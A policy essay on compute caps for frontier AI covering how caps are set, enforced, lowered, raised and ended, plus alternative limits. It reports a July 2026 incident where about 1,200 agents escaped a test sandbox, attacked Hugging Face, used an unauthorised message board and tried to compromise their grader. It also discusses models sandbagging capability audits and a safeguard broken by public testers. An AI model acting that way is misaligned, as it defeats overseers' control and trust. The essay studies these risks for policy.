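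If either country could lower the cap alone, it would fall to 10^23 in this example. It would stay there until both agreed to raise it, even if new evidence had convinced China and almost everyone else that 10^24 was safe. A country might also demand a reduction because its rival's companies relied more on large models, while claiming the reason was safety. Each government would see these risks before signing, and might refuse to join or insist on a high starting cap. Unilateral reductions could still work with some restrictions. For example, the treaty could limit each reduction to a factor of 3, require the technical body to confirm the evidence, and let the reduction expire after a year unless the other country agreed to extend it.

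A formula would avoid much of the bargaining. The technical body could measure how much compute developers need to reach a fixed score on an agreed set of tests, and set

new cap = old cap × (compute needed this year / compute needed last year)

If reaching the score took 8 × 10^23 FLOP last year and takes 2 × 10^23 this year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP also falls by a factor of four, to 2.5 × 10^23. This happens automatically, so no party to the treaty has to propose the change or accuse another of wrongdoing.

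Errors in the measured rate compound each year. If the compute needed really falls by a factor of 10 a year and the measured factor is 3, the cap is about 11 times too high after two years. If the true factor is 1.5, the cap is a quarter of what it should be. Developers could also manipulate the measurement by training inefficiently in the runs that inspectors see. A formula is safer if its reductions must stay within a fixed range, for instance a factor of 2 to 5 a year, and anything outside that range requires a vote.

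Scheduled reviews are slower, but they let people ask why the numbers changed. Miotti's yearly interval seems about right for a cap without research restrictions. MIRI's three-year interval would be far too long by itself, although the draft relies on its technical body between conferences. The most sensible approach is probably to combine a modest automatic reduction each year with a review that can correct it and an emergency power for surprises. The emergency period should be longer than 30 days because governments may need more time to examine the evidence.

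No procedure can force a powerful country to accept a lower limit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes this point about a related limit on clusters of chips that lack built-in devices for enforcing the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to renegotiate that limit continuously, tightening it if oversight works badly or small clusters prove more dangerous than expected, and loosening it if things go well. A country that can make its own chips could always ignore the outcome. It could ignore a compute cap too, so the voting rule matters less than whether the leading countries still want the treaty.

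### Who loses when the cap falls

Lowering the cap affects some methods more than others. Suppose the compute needed to train a good transformer falls by a factor of 3 in a year, and the parties lower the cap from 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP to match. Transformer developers could still train models as good as before, but a team whose different design became no more efficient that year would lose two-thirds of its permitted compute with no efficiency gain to make up for it. Progress tends to be fastest where most people work, so repeated reductions would favour the dominant method, and developers of an alternative might never be allowed enough compute to find out how well it works.

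The parties could avoid some of this by lowering the cap only for the methods that had improved. Inspectors would then have to decide which method a developer was using. That is difficult, but MIRI's list of permitted methods already depends on it.

Each reduction would also privilege older models trained above the new cap. A company that trained a model at 10^24 FLOP the month before the cap fell could presumably keep it, while a newcomer would have to train with less compute. The newcomer could still match the older model, but only if the cap fell no faster than training methods improved and the improved methods were not kept secret.

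Notice periods involve a similar trade-off. Six months' notice, as in the Montreal Protocol, gives a university time to finish a run it has already paid for, but it also gives every large company time to start and finish a hundred-day run at the old limit. An immediate reduction prevents this, but it is harder on a research group that has spent its only grant on rented chips than on a large company, which can redesign its run more easily.

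### How small a violation inspectors can find

The cap can't fall indefinitely, because smaller training runs need fewer chips and are harder for inspectors to detect. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold, or equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working. For finding undeclared data centres, they put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Facilities of that size are mostly detectable, but smaller ones are much harder to find.

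The formula for counting compute from the hardware also gives the time a facility needs to exceed the cap. At 40% utilisation in FP16, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 2.9 days. The table shows the same calculation for smaller facilities and lower caps.

| Facility | Detection | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
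| 10,000 H100s | Mostly possible | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 H100s | Much harder | 1 month | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 100 H100s | Harder still | 10 months | 1 month | 3 days |

These times are conservative. With FP8 numbers and 50% utilisation, which MIRI assumes elsewhere, the same chips would need only two-fifths as long.

The strictest caps are already so low that a developer could exceed them in a facility too small for outsiders to detect reliably. In a hundred days, 10,000 H100s can perform about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Exceeding a cap above that level in the same time would take more chips, in a facility that inspectors would probably notice, but exceeding a cap of 10^25 takes only about 2,900. If a treaty started with a cap of 10^27 and the parties lowered it by a factor of 3 a year, it would fall below 3.4 × 10^25 after about three years. At a factor of 16 a year, that would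 take about 15 months.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 is uncertain. It rests on a single open analysis, in which the satellite classifier missed all four small sites in its sample. One analysis can show that facilities of that size are detectable, but not that smaller ones are undetectable. Intelligence agencies may do better than published research. Scher and colleagues also think these agencies could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and would rely on national authorities, with powers such as compulsory reporting, to find smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, however, assumes that nobody is trying to avoid detection. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undeclared facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

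The number of places to check also grows quickly as the limit falls. Worldwide, an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres are above 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need, and an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 are above 100 kilowatts.

The proposed solution is for inspectors to track every new AI chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored facility, instead of searching for buildings. A few companies control the essential steps. For example, TSMC dominates advanced packaging, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. If inspectors know where each chip is, lowering the limit does not by itself make their job impossible, because they monitor chips the same way in small and large clusters. Enforcement does get more expensive, since more owners have enough chips to break the rules.

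This is a good reply for chips not yet made. For existing chips, inspectors would still have to build an inventory when the treaty starts, and any chips they missed would become more useful each year. For example, 1,000 H100s missing from the inventory could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, twelve times the strictest cap. If methods improved by a factor of 3 a year, those chips could do as much after one year as 3,000 H100s with today's methods, and as much as 9,000 after two, until they wore out. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which matter more as the cap falls. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking.

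Lowering the cap would also give the parties a reason to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. At 40% utilisation in FP16, 16 H100s take five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only six months to reach 10^23. To keep the five-year delay after a tenfold reduction, the parties would have to monitor every cluster of two or more H100s. Many university groups that never intended to train anything near the cap would then need inspectors, while someone with unregistered chips would be no easier to find.

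Drafters who trust chip tracking can therefore lower the cap a long way. If they rely mainly on satellites, they would have to stop at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the initial caps in the three strictest proposals.

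## Raising the limit or ending the treaty

A cap that can fall but never rise would keep AI development within the limits its drafters chose, whatever researchers later learned about safety. Most supporters of a cap see it as a way to gain time, so the parties eventually have to decide whether larger training runs have become safe. Finke studied how a treaty could provide for that decision. He calls a condition for raising the cap a relaxation condition. A termination condition ends the whole agreement. In practice the two can have the same effect, because a cap that rises high enough no longer restricts anyone.

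Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap like MIRI's, and that some countries outside the treaty have a much smaller but real ability to develop frontier AI. He also assumes that no party can remotely switch off another's chips, so countries comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Eight treaties that don't define success

Finke looked for precedents in eight treaty regimes: the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate, and the ozone treaties. None states criteria for ending the whole agreement once its purpose is achieved. Their exit terms mostly cover countries that want to leave before then. The notice a country must give ranges from three months under the Biological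 Weapons Convention to two years under the naval treaty.

A ban on biological weapons doesn't need to say when it should end, because there is no point at which the weapons become safe. Supporters of a temporary compute cap expect larger training runs to become safe eventually, but they have few earlier treaties to use as a model for lifting the cap.

Some of these treaties had a fixed term. START was to last 15 years, but the Soviet Union collapsed long before that term ended. A later treaty, New START, was to last ten years, with an extension of up to five. The parties extended it shortly before it would have ended, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired. A fixed term forces governments to decide what comes next, but it doesn't ensure that they agree.

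Leaving out an exit clause would not make a cap permanent either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty if they all consent. A single country can leave a treaty that has no exit clause if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Otherwise, it can appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks the most likely such change is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance to overtake its members. However, the rule covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and a government would struggle to claim that nobody foresaw a danger researchers had already described.

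### Seven ways to decide

Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, given here in his order of importance. Accuracy is whether meeting the condition means that the risks are under control, even if companies try to meet it only on paper and others try to stop it being met. Sovereignty is whether a government that changes its mind still has a plausible way out. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Precedent is whether similar conditions have worked before.

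| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |
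| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of one global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

These are one author's judgements, and some are debatable. He rates the precedent for having no condition as low in his text but medium in his table. He grades the absence of incidents as highly verifiable but notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. He mentions a database with 370 incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious people. Anyone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause a few more incidents. A few years without incidents while models are small would also provide little evidence about large models.

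A single global project would resemble the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues propose. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the cap could rise, that country could keep the cap in place by staying out.

Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option with a high grade for accuracy. The parties could appoint a council of experts to judge it, for example by estimating how likely AI is to kill everyone in the next 25 years with the treaty and without it. Finke's wording of the rule would end the treaty if the risk were substantially lower with it in place, but this must be a slip, since that is a reason to keep the treaty.

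Governments may not want to hand such a broad question to a council, so Finke also considers narrower ones:

- Researchers could prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements. Many developers consider this intractable.
- A capable model could withstand a long, determined attempt to make it produce harmful output. In Finke's example, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people managed it within five days.
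- Researchers could explain a model's outputs completely through the concepts it computes with. They have not agreed on how to measure this.

Finke recommends none of these by itself. The second example shows how easily a condition could raise a cap too early, since a treaty that relied on the 3,000 hours would have raised its cap just before the safeguard failed. The first and third could also narrow research. If the cap rose only when someone had explained the concepts inside a neural network, developers of a different kind of system might have no way to qualify, even if theirs was safer. A condition based on what a system does would leave more methods open than one based on a particular safety technique.

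### Five years, and then a decision

Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. During that time, the parties set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions must address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties can't agree on the conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country can also withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

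The idea of writing the conditions later comes from the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries promised to study the problem and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses this by applying the limits from the start and leaving only the conditions for relaxing them until later. That seems sensible, because nobody can write good conditions today and the new organisation could watch how safety research develops under the cap.

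The proposal is weakest if the parties disagree, because the extension needs their agreement. A government that wants larger training runs could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the cap to end. Finke suggests that the consent of only some parties might be enough. This would stop a small country from ending the cap, but the consent of both the United States and China would surely still be needed.

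The MIRI draft has no end date, and the United States and China can each veto a higher cap, so the cap stays in place by default. If one of them had strong models from before the treaty, it could block an increase to protect its lead. A compromise would be to raise the cap automatically by a small amount each year until the parties agreed on something else. A country could then neither freeze the cap nor end it abruptly by refusing to negotiate.

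Finke gives no particular reason for choosing five years. Scher and colleagues think a pause of that length might reduce risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want a treaty that could last for decades. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, explains why the right length is hard to choose. In this economic model, extra time helps only as far as safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how productive that research is. A short delay adds a lot of protection if the research is productive, but the same protection could take many years if it is not. It is therefore reasonable to review the treaty after five years, but not to have it expire automatically then.

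### Leaving early

The four-month notice period is based on how quickly a data centre can be built. Finke imagines a country outside the treaty that has acquired enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The treaty's members need to be free of it in time to stay ahead. Finke chooses four months because that is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken so far. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international agreements.

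This reasoning depends on a high cap. Finke assumes a limit roughly equal to the compute that one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the outsider needs only about 120 H100s for a hundred days and could put them in an existing server room. Finke acknowledges that construction would be faster at a smaller scale.

He also pays more attention to the country that leaves than to those that stay. Suppose a member has 100,000 H100s serving customers. It could switch them to training on the day its notice ends and perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in the next four months, at 40% utilisation in FP16. The other members would have had four months to prepare, and the obvious way to prepare is to plan the same switch.

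Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is an odd precedent, since Japan ended it for everyone by giving notice.

The MIRI draft makes leaving much harder. A country must give twelve months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Afterwards, other countries could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These terms protect the countries that stay, but they leave little of the right to withdraw. Governments would notice this before signing, and Finke warns that a country with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after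 it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Other answers to when it is safe

MIRI suggests several possible conditions for ending its proposed halt: a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious global AI project under international monitoring. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Governments might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

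The first condition may be hard to meet under MIRI's own cap. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in very capable systems, which researchers could not train under the cap. A good record with small models would therefore be weak evidence, and researchers could not build a record with large ones until the cap was raised. They could study large models that predate the treaty, but these might not be capable enough to show the problems. The global project could address this by increasing capability in small steps and testing each one. MIRI's conditions would work better as a sequence than as a list that must be completed before anything changes.

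The conditional treaty of Scholefield and colleagues mostly avoids this difficulty because it has no fixed ban to lift. After a pause, development of a model presumably resumes once its developer has convinced the safety institutes. Developers could show that a new method is safe without waiting for global agreement, which is good for variety, but every decision would depend on today's immature tests. The same review describes a proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues to prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. That is the right reason to end a ban, but the proposal does not specify how to determine when those mechanisms are adequate.

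Some people, including Aguirre according to Finke, think that certain capabilities should never be built. A treaty could ban superintelligence permanently and still raise the compute cap if the parties could reliably tell that the larger models were not superintelligent, so Finke's inference that a treaty based on this view should have no relaxation condition doesn't quite follow. If the parties couldn't tell, anyone who wants a permanent ban would have good reason to oppose every large increase, including those that would only have produced better medical models.

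### Compute overhang

Ending a temporary cap could be dangerous. Companies may go on buying chips and improving their methods while the cap lasts, and they can use everything at once when it ends. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that lifting a pause all at once would cause a rapid jump in capability. She notes that the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause, a dollar would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from rapid jumps in capability. When progress is gradual, developers can use well-tested models to help align slightly better ones, and they have time to notice and correct mistakes.

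She also expects the decision to lift a pause to be chaotic. Countries would quarrel about the date, and those outside the pause would catch up and create pressure to end it quickly. But she assumes that the pause is not global, so her argument applies less to a treaty that covers every country with many chips.

Belrose's figures suggest that cheaper chips would be a fairly small part of the overhang. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year without a cap. That is far faster than chips get cheaper, and most of the growth comes from spending more. A low cap also creates a large overhang on its first day, because companies could already train far above it.

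The capability formula from Ho, Denain and colleagues, in which multiplying training compute by a factor f adds 0.168 × ln(f) to a model's score, gives a rough idea of the size. Suppose the largest companies can afford 10^27 FLOP when the treaty starts, and chips become four times cheaper over the next five years. If the treaty then expires, the same budget buys 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Under a cap of 10^24, legal training compute rises by a factor of 4,000 and the score by about 1.4, more than the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Under a cap of 10^27, it rises by a factor of four and the score by only 0.23. (The formula is uncertain, so these figures are no more than illustrations.)

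So if spending stays constant, the level of the cap matters more than how long it lasts. A stricter cap gives more protection while in force but is far more dangerous to let expire. This is another reason not to combine MIRI's cap with Finke's default.

Unused chips could also weaken a treaty before it ends. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. After two years of compute doubling every six months, it would need only 5.7. In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating is worth its cost to both countries for just under 19 months. Halving that cost extends the period to almost 32 months. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact durations are not reliable, but the mechanism is plausible. A five-year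 agreement would need cheap monitoring, slower growth in chips, or both.

### Ways to make the jump smaller

There is little evidence that overhangs happen. AI Impacts, a research group, concluded that other technologies had shown nothing similar. One reader objected that research limits progress in most technologies, while compute may be the limit in AI, and compute gets cheaper during a pause. A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* agreed that pausing and then removing every limit would make a sudden jump more likely, but disputed that anyone had proposed this.

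A treaty could also limit chip production. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. That would leave hardly any overhang, but it would also remove the chips that run today's models and make the cap very hard to undo. They decided against this, and their draft lets factories keep producing chips under supervision, so the stock could still grow.

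Weaker investment could have a similar effect without a rule. A company that may not train above 10^24 FLOP has no reason to build a data centre for a run of 10^27. But it would still want chips to serve customers, and it could later use many of them for training. An announced end date would also weaken this effect, because companies that expect the cap to expire in year five have a strong reason to start building in year four. Finke makes the same point about fixed time limits.

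*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a blog post with a deliberately simple model, separates overhangs in investment, hardware and software, and concludes that shrinking one enlarges the others. If that is right, a ban on research would not remove the problem, because researchers could still find the missed improvements after the ban ended. This is a reason to control how fast the cap rises as well as what people do under it.

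### A tenfold increase, at once or in steps

Suppose the parties decide to raise the cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. They can do this in one step or in five equal steps a year apart, each by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. Better methods also add 0.297 to the score each year, as in the study by Ho, Denain and colleagues. The gain in score since the decision is then

0.168 × ln(new cap / old cap) + 0.297 × years

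assuming that developers train up to the cap as soon as it rises.

| Time since the decision | Cap, one step | Gain in score | Cap, five steps | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10^25 FLOP | 0.39 | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.08 |
| 1 year | 10^25 | 0.68 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 0.45 |
| 2 years | 10^25 | 0.98 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 0.83 |
| 3 years | 10^25 | 1.28 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.20 |
| 4 years | 10^25 | 1.57 | 10^25 | 1.57 |

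Both schedules reach the same level after four years. The single step raises the score by 0.39 almost at once, a gain that would take about eight months at the frontier's recent pace. With five steps, the score rises by 0.37 a year, still slower than the 0.55 a year without a cap. Extra chips don't change this, because nobody may use more than the cap allows. Belrose objects that even with a gradual phase-out, the hardware available for legal training would improve faster than it would have without a pause. That is true if the parties raise the cap quickly enough to use up the whole overhang, but they can raise it more slowly.

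An average score can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that a search of the research literature found few dramatic jumps. Its two examples, on mathematical word problems and on a reasoning test, came with increases in training compute of about tenfold or more. Two cases are weak evidence, but they favour raising the limit by a factor of 1.6 at a time over a single tenfold increase. Inspectors would then have a year to test the new models after each small increase. This only helps if they can stop the next increase when they find a problem, so the limit should not keep rising automatically after a failed test.

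Raising the limit in smaller steps delays some projects. The hospital group that wants to train a protein model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could start immediately after a single large increase, but with five smaller increases it would have to wait two years.

Raising the cap in small steps, rather than tenfold at once, would probably help smaller developers keep up. Right after a tenfold increase, a hundred-day run at the new cap would take about 1,200 H100s and cost $10 million at MIRI's price. After the first small step, it would take about 190 H100s and cost $1.6 million, which a university might be able to find each year. The single increase would favour companies that already had the chips.

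Chips that a slow schedule leaves idle could also go to safety research. In Gan's model of risk ceilings, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to follow its original path. Companies would be more likely to use the spare chips to serve customers, unless the treaty made safety work a condition of the next increase.

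## Risks and technologies that a training limit does not cover

A cap on training compute does not restrict how many copies of a model its owner runs or what those copies do, and chips that the cap keeps out of training can still run existing models. The cap is measured in FLOP, a unit that suits today's chips better than some that engineers may build later. People who want to slow AI down have proposed other limits, including limits on computing speed, on the abilities models show in tests, and on the compute a company uses for research.

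### Trained models and large numbers of agents

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the isolated environment where OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test. (An agent is an AI system that can carry out a task on a computer without a person directing each step.) According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 95% of them ran an internal OpenAI research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system grading them.

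Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

A strict cap adopted a few years earlier might have prevented OpenAI from training these models. Once they existed, a limit on new training runs could not have stopped the attack.

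Models small enough to be legal can also run in large numbers. Under the usual rule of thumb, 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 91 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so an agent that generates 50 tokens a second uses about 9 × 10^12 FLOP/s. The 120 H100s that trained the model in a hundred days could run about 13,000 such agents at once if they kept working at the same efficiency. Chips usually generate text less efficiently than they train models, but even at a fifth of that efficiency, they could run about 2,600 agents, more than twice as many as in the July incident. The cap would not limit the number of agents, though it would still help by making each one less capable than it might have been.

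### Chips that a FLOP count describes badly

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, lists three things that inspectors can measure about computing hardware: operations per second, memory, and the connections between devices. A cap in FLOP counts only operations. This works fairly well for training today's models on today's chips, but it can mislead for other uses, such as generating text, where the chip often spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. A new chip with the arithmetic speed of an H100 and three times its memory speed would count as one H100-equivalent by its FLOP/s, but it might generate text up to three times as fast.

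Some chips might not perform countable operations. An analogue chip can multiply numbers by passing electric currents through resistors, without using floating-point operations. Inspectors could instead calculate compute from the model, counting six operations per parameter per token, which gives the same total whichever chip is used. This calculation would not work for a new method that has no parameters or tokens, so the parties would need to agree on a separate rule for it.

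A practical compromise is to convert every chip to H100-equivalents and publish the conversion ratios. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies do this in regular reports. Outsiders could then dispute a ratio, but one ratio per chip can't be right for every use. A wrong ratio could also affect which chips stay on the market. If officials rated an unfamiliar chip at three H100s when it did the work of one, its buyers would use up their legal allowance three times as fast, and few companies would want it.

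The parties would need a fast way to revise both these ratios and the cap. LawAI, a legal research group, advises making legal definitions quick and easy to update.

### Limits on computing speed

Aguirre's plan would also prohibit running an AI system at more than 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. A training cap does not limit how fast a system runs, and Aguirre warns that superintelligent systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups far larger and more effective than any human organisation.

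At 10^20 FLOP/s, however, a company could run about 11 million agents of the kind described above, so 1,200 of them would use about 0.01% of the limit. The models in the July incident may well have been larger, but even if each agent had used a hundred times as much compute, the whole swarm would have used only about 1% of the limit. A developer would exceed the limit by running an enormous model very fast or tens of millions of small ones together.

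A limit low enough to restrict 1,200 agents would also stop companies from serving ordinary customers, unless it applied only to copies working on the same task. Inspectors would find it hard to tell from the hardware whether copies were sharing a task, because the chips do the same arithmetic either way.

A speed limit lets developers train a model however they like. It mainly restricts methods that use a lot of compute to produce each answer quickly, which a training cap tends to favour. A treaty with both limits would therefore push research in one direction less strongly than a training cap alone would.

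### Limits on tested capabilities

A limit on capabilities depends on what a system can do, so it covers small models, new chips and unfamiliar methods. Holland & Knight describe a possible "checkpoint" of this kind. If a model could exploit software flaws by itself at more than a set success rate, its developer would have to pass certain alignment checks before developing or releasing it further.

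*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes that auditors test companies' internal AI models as well as the ones they sell. Auditors could use a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally with some private tests that companies can't prepare for. A company might still train its models to deliberately do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model on the tested task to see whether its score jumps, and by having AI systems review the company's research records.

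This kind of limit leaves developers freer to choose their methods than any compute threshold does, because a transformer and a new design with the same abilities would face the same rule. But a combined score could miss a model that is mediocre at most things and very good at one dangerous thing, so auditors would need separate tests for the abilities that worry them most. Even then, a low score can't prove that an ability is absent.

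The group's preferred rule limits risk itself. Independent assessors with access to each company would estimate how likely its work is to cause a catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, for example a 1% existential risk per month. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the combined risk would be 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%. The group derives its figure from an illustration in which development at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and the rule cuts this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the remaining risk averages roughly 1% a month for each. The group acknowledges that this threshold is far higher than aviation standards allow, but warns that companies might find even 1% extremely difficult to achieve when AI is changing so fast.

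A risk limit would allow more variety in training methods than a compute cap. Suppose a safer training method needs ten times as much compute as the usual one. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would restrict that method to models as good as the usual method produces with 10^23, whereas a risk limit would give developers a reason to choose it. But a risk limit depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them for low estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project concedes that compute limits are harder to abuse in this way.

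### Limits on the share of compute used for research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. A cap on single training runs would hardly restrict this research, since most of it consists of smaller experiments and AI agents writing and testing code. Dean and Larsen propose measuring all of a company's computing and limiting the share used to improve its models.

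The company would keep a log of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the hours used, the type of chip, who started the work, and the code or model involved. If an AI agent started a job, the log would link the job to that agent. The company would then convert the hours to H100-equivalents and use AI and human reviewers to separate capabilities research from everything else.

Capabilities research here includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal use of AI that supports this work. Research that improves both safety and capabilities also counts. The definition therefore covers much of what the treaty drafts leave out, such as synthetic data and repeated rounds of post-training. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition has no sharp boundary and many edge cases.

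The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It would also describe around 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. A capabilities project wrongly placed in this group would have about a 96% chance of appearing among the 30 if it used a tenth of the group's compute (1 − 0.9^30), but only a 26% chance if it used a hundredth. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure.

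In Dean and Larsen's example, without pacing, a company uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research. That figure seems to combine 64% for the research itself and 2% for customers' use that the company later trains on. With pacing, capabilities research falls to 20% of the compute, and 51% serves customers.

The proposers consider this basic method too weak to verify a slowdown by itself, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they claim that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%. That is almost a third more research than it admitted, but still far below 66%. The 6% figure is the proposers' own estimate, and the system would have to work inside companies that have reasons to hide their research, so a treaty should not rely on it before a trial.

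A bigger problem is that limiting research to a share of a company's compute lets research compute grow with the total. Going from 66% to 20% cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3, but if the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute will be back at the old level after about 13 months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends starting with a hard cap on a company's total research compute, which avoids this. Its author thinks six-month pauses on training runs, taxes on AI output and bans on new data centres would all have significant downsides.

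The AI Futures Project suggests stricter shares, with at least 70% of compute serving outside customers, at least 25% going to safety research, and at most 5% left for capabilities research. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish its results and most of its code. A company could still use its safety compute for capabilities research, but its competitors would benefit from the published work without having to do it themselves. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, small enough to be tolerable even if companies used all of it for capabilities research.

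Its modelling also shows a drawback of a constant share, which adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The group thinks time is more valuable later, when the risks are greater and the models can help with safety research.

A share limit does not ban any design or size of model. A company could spend its 20% on one huge transformer or on fifty strange ideas, although with less compute to spend it might drop the strange ideas first. The rule does favor developers with more compute. A company with a million H100s could use 200,000 for research, and one with a thousand could use 200, whereas a training cap sets the same maximum run for both. A start-up without customers could not meet a requirement to spend 70% of its compute on serving them. Applying the limit only to frontier companies would solve this and give newcomers a chance to catch up, but their research would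 be unrestricted until they did.

### Delays before release

The American government delayed the release of AI models in 2026 without a treaty or a new law. In June, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which companies would give the government access to models for up to 30 days before release. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, over the following eight weeks, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and for two weeks only selected organisations could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

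Governments can act on a model within days. But the White House said it would keep the framework secret. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by a former member of the White House staff, says that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. Secret standards would be hardest on developers of unfamiliar systems. A company with another large language model can at least guess what officials will ask, because those officials have seen similar models.

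A fixed delay can also expire before evaluators finish testing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds this weakness in a proposed framework that requires a government evaluation before release. The evaluators could not block the model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it. The rule's effectiveness would therefore depend on the agency's staff and tools.

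Release delays do not restrict training or stop a company from using its own models internally in the meantime. About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran a model that OpenAI had not released. Elon Musk's suggestion has the same gap. He said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

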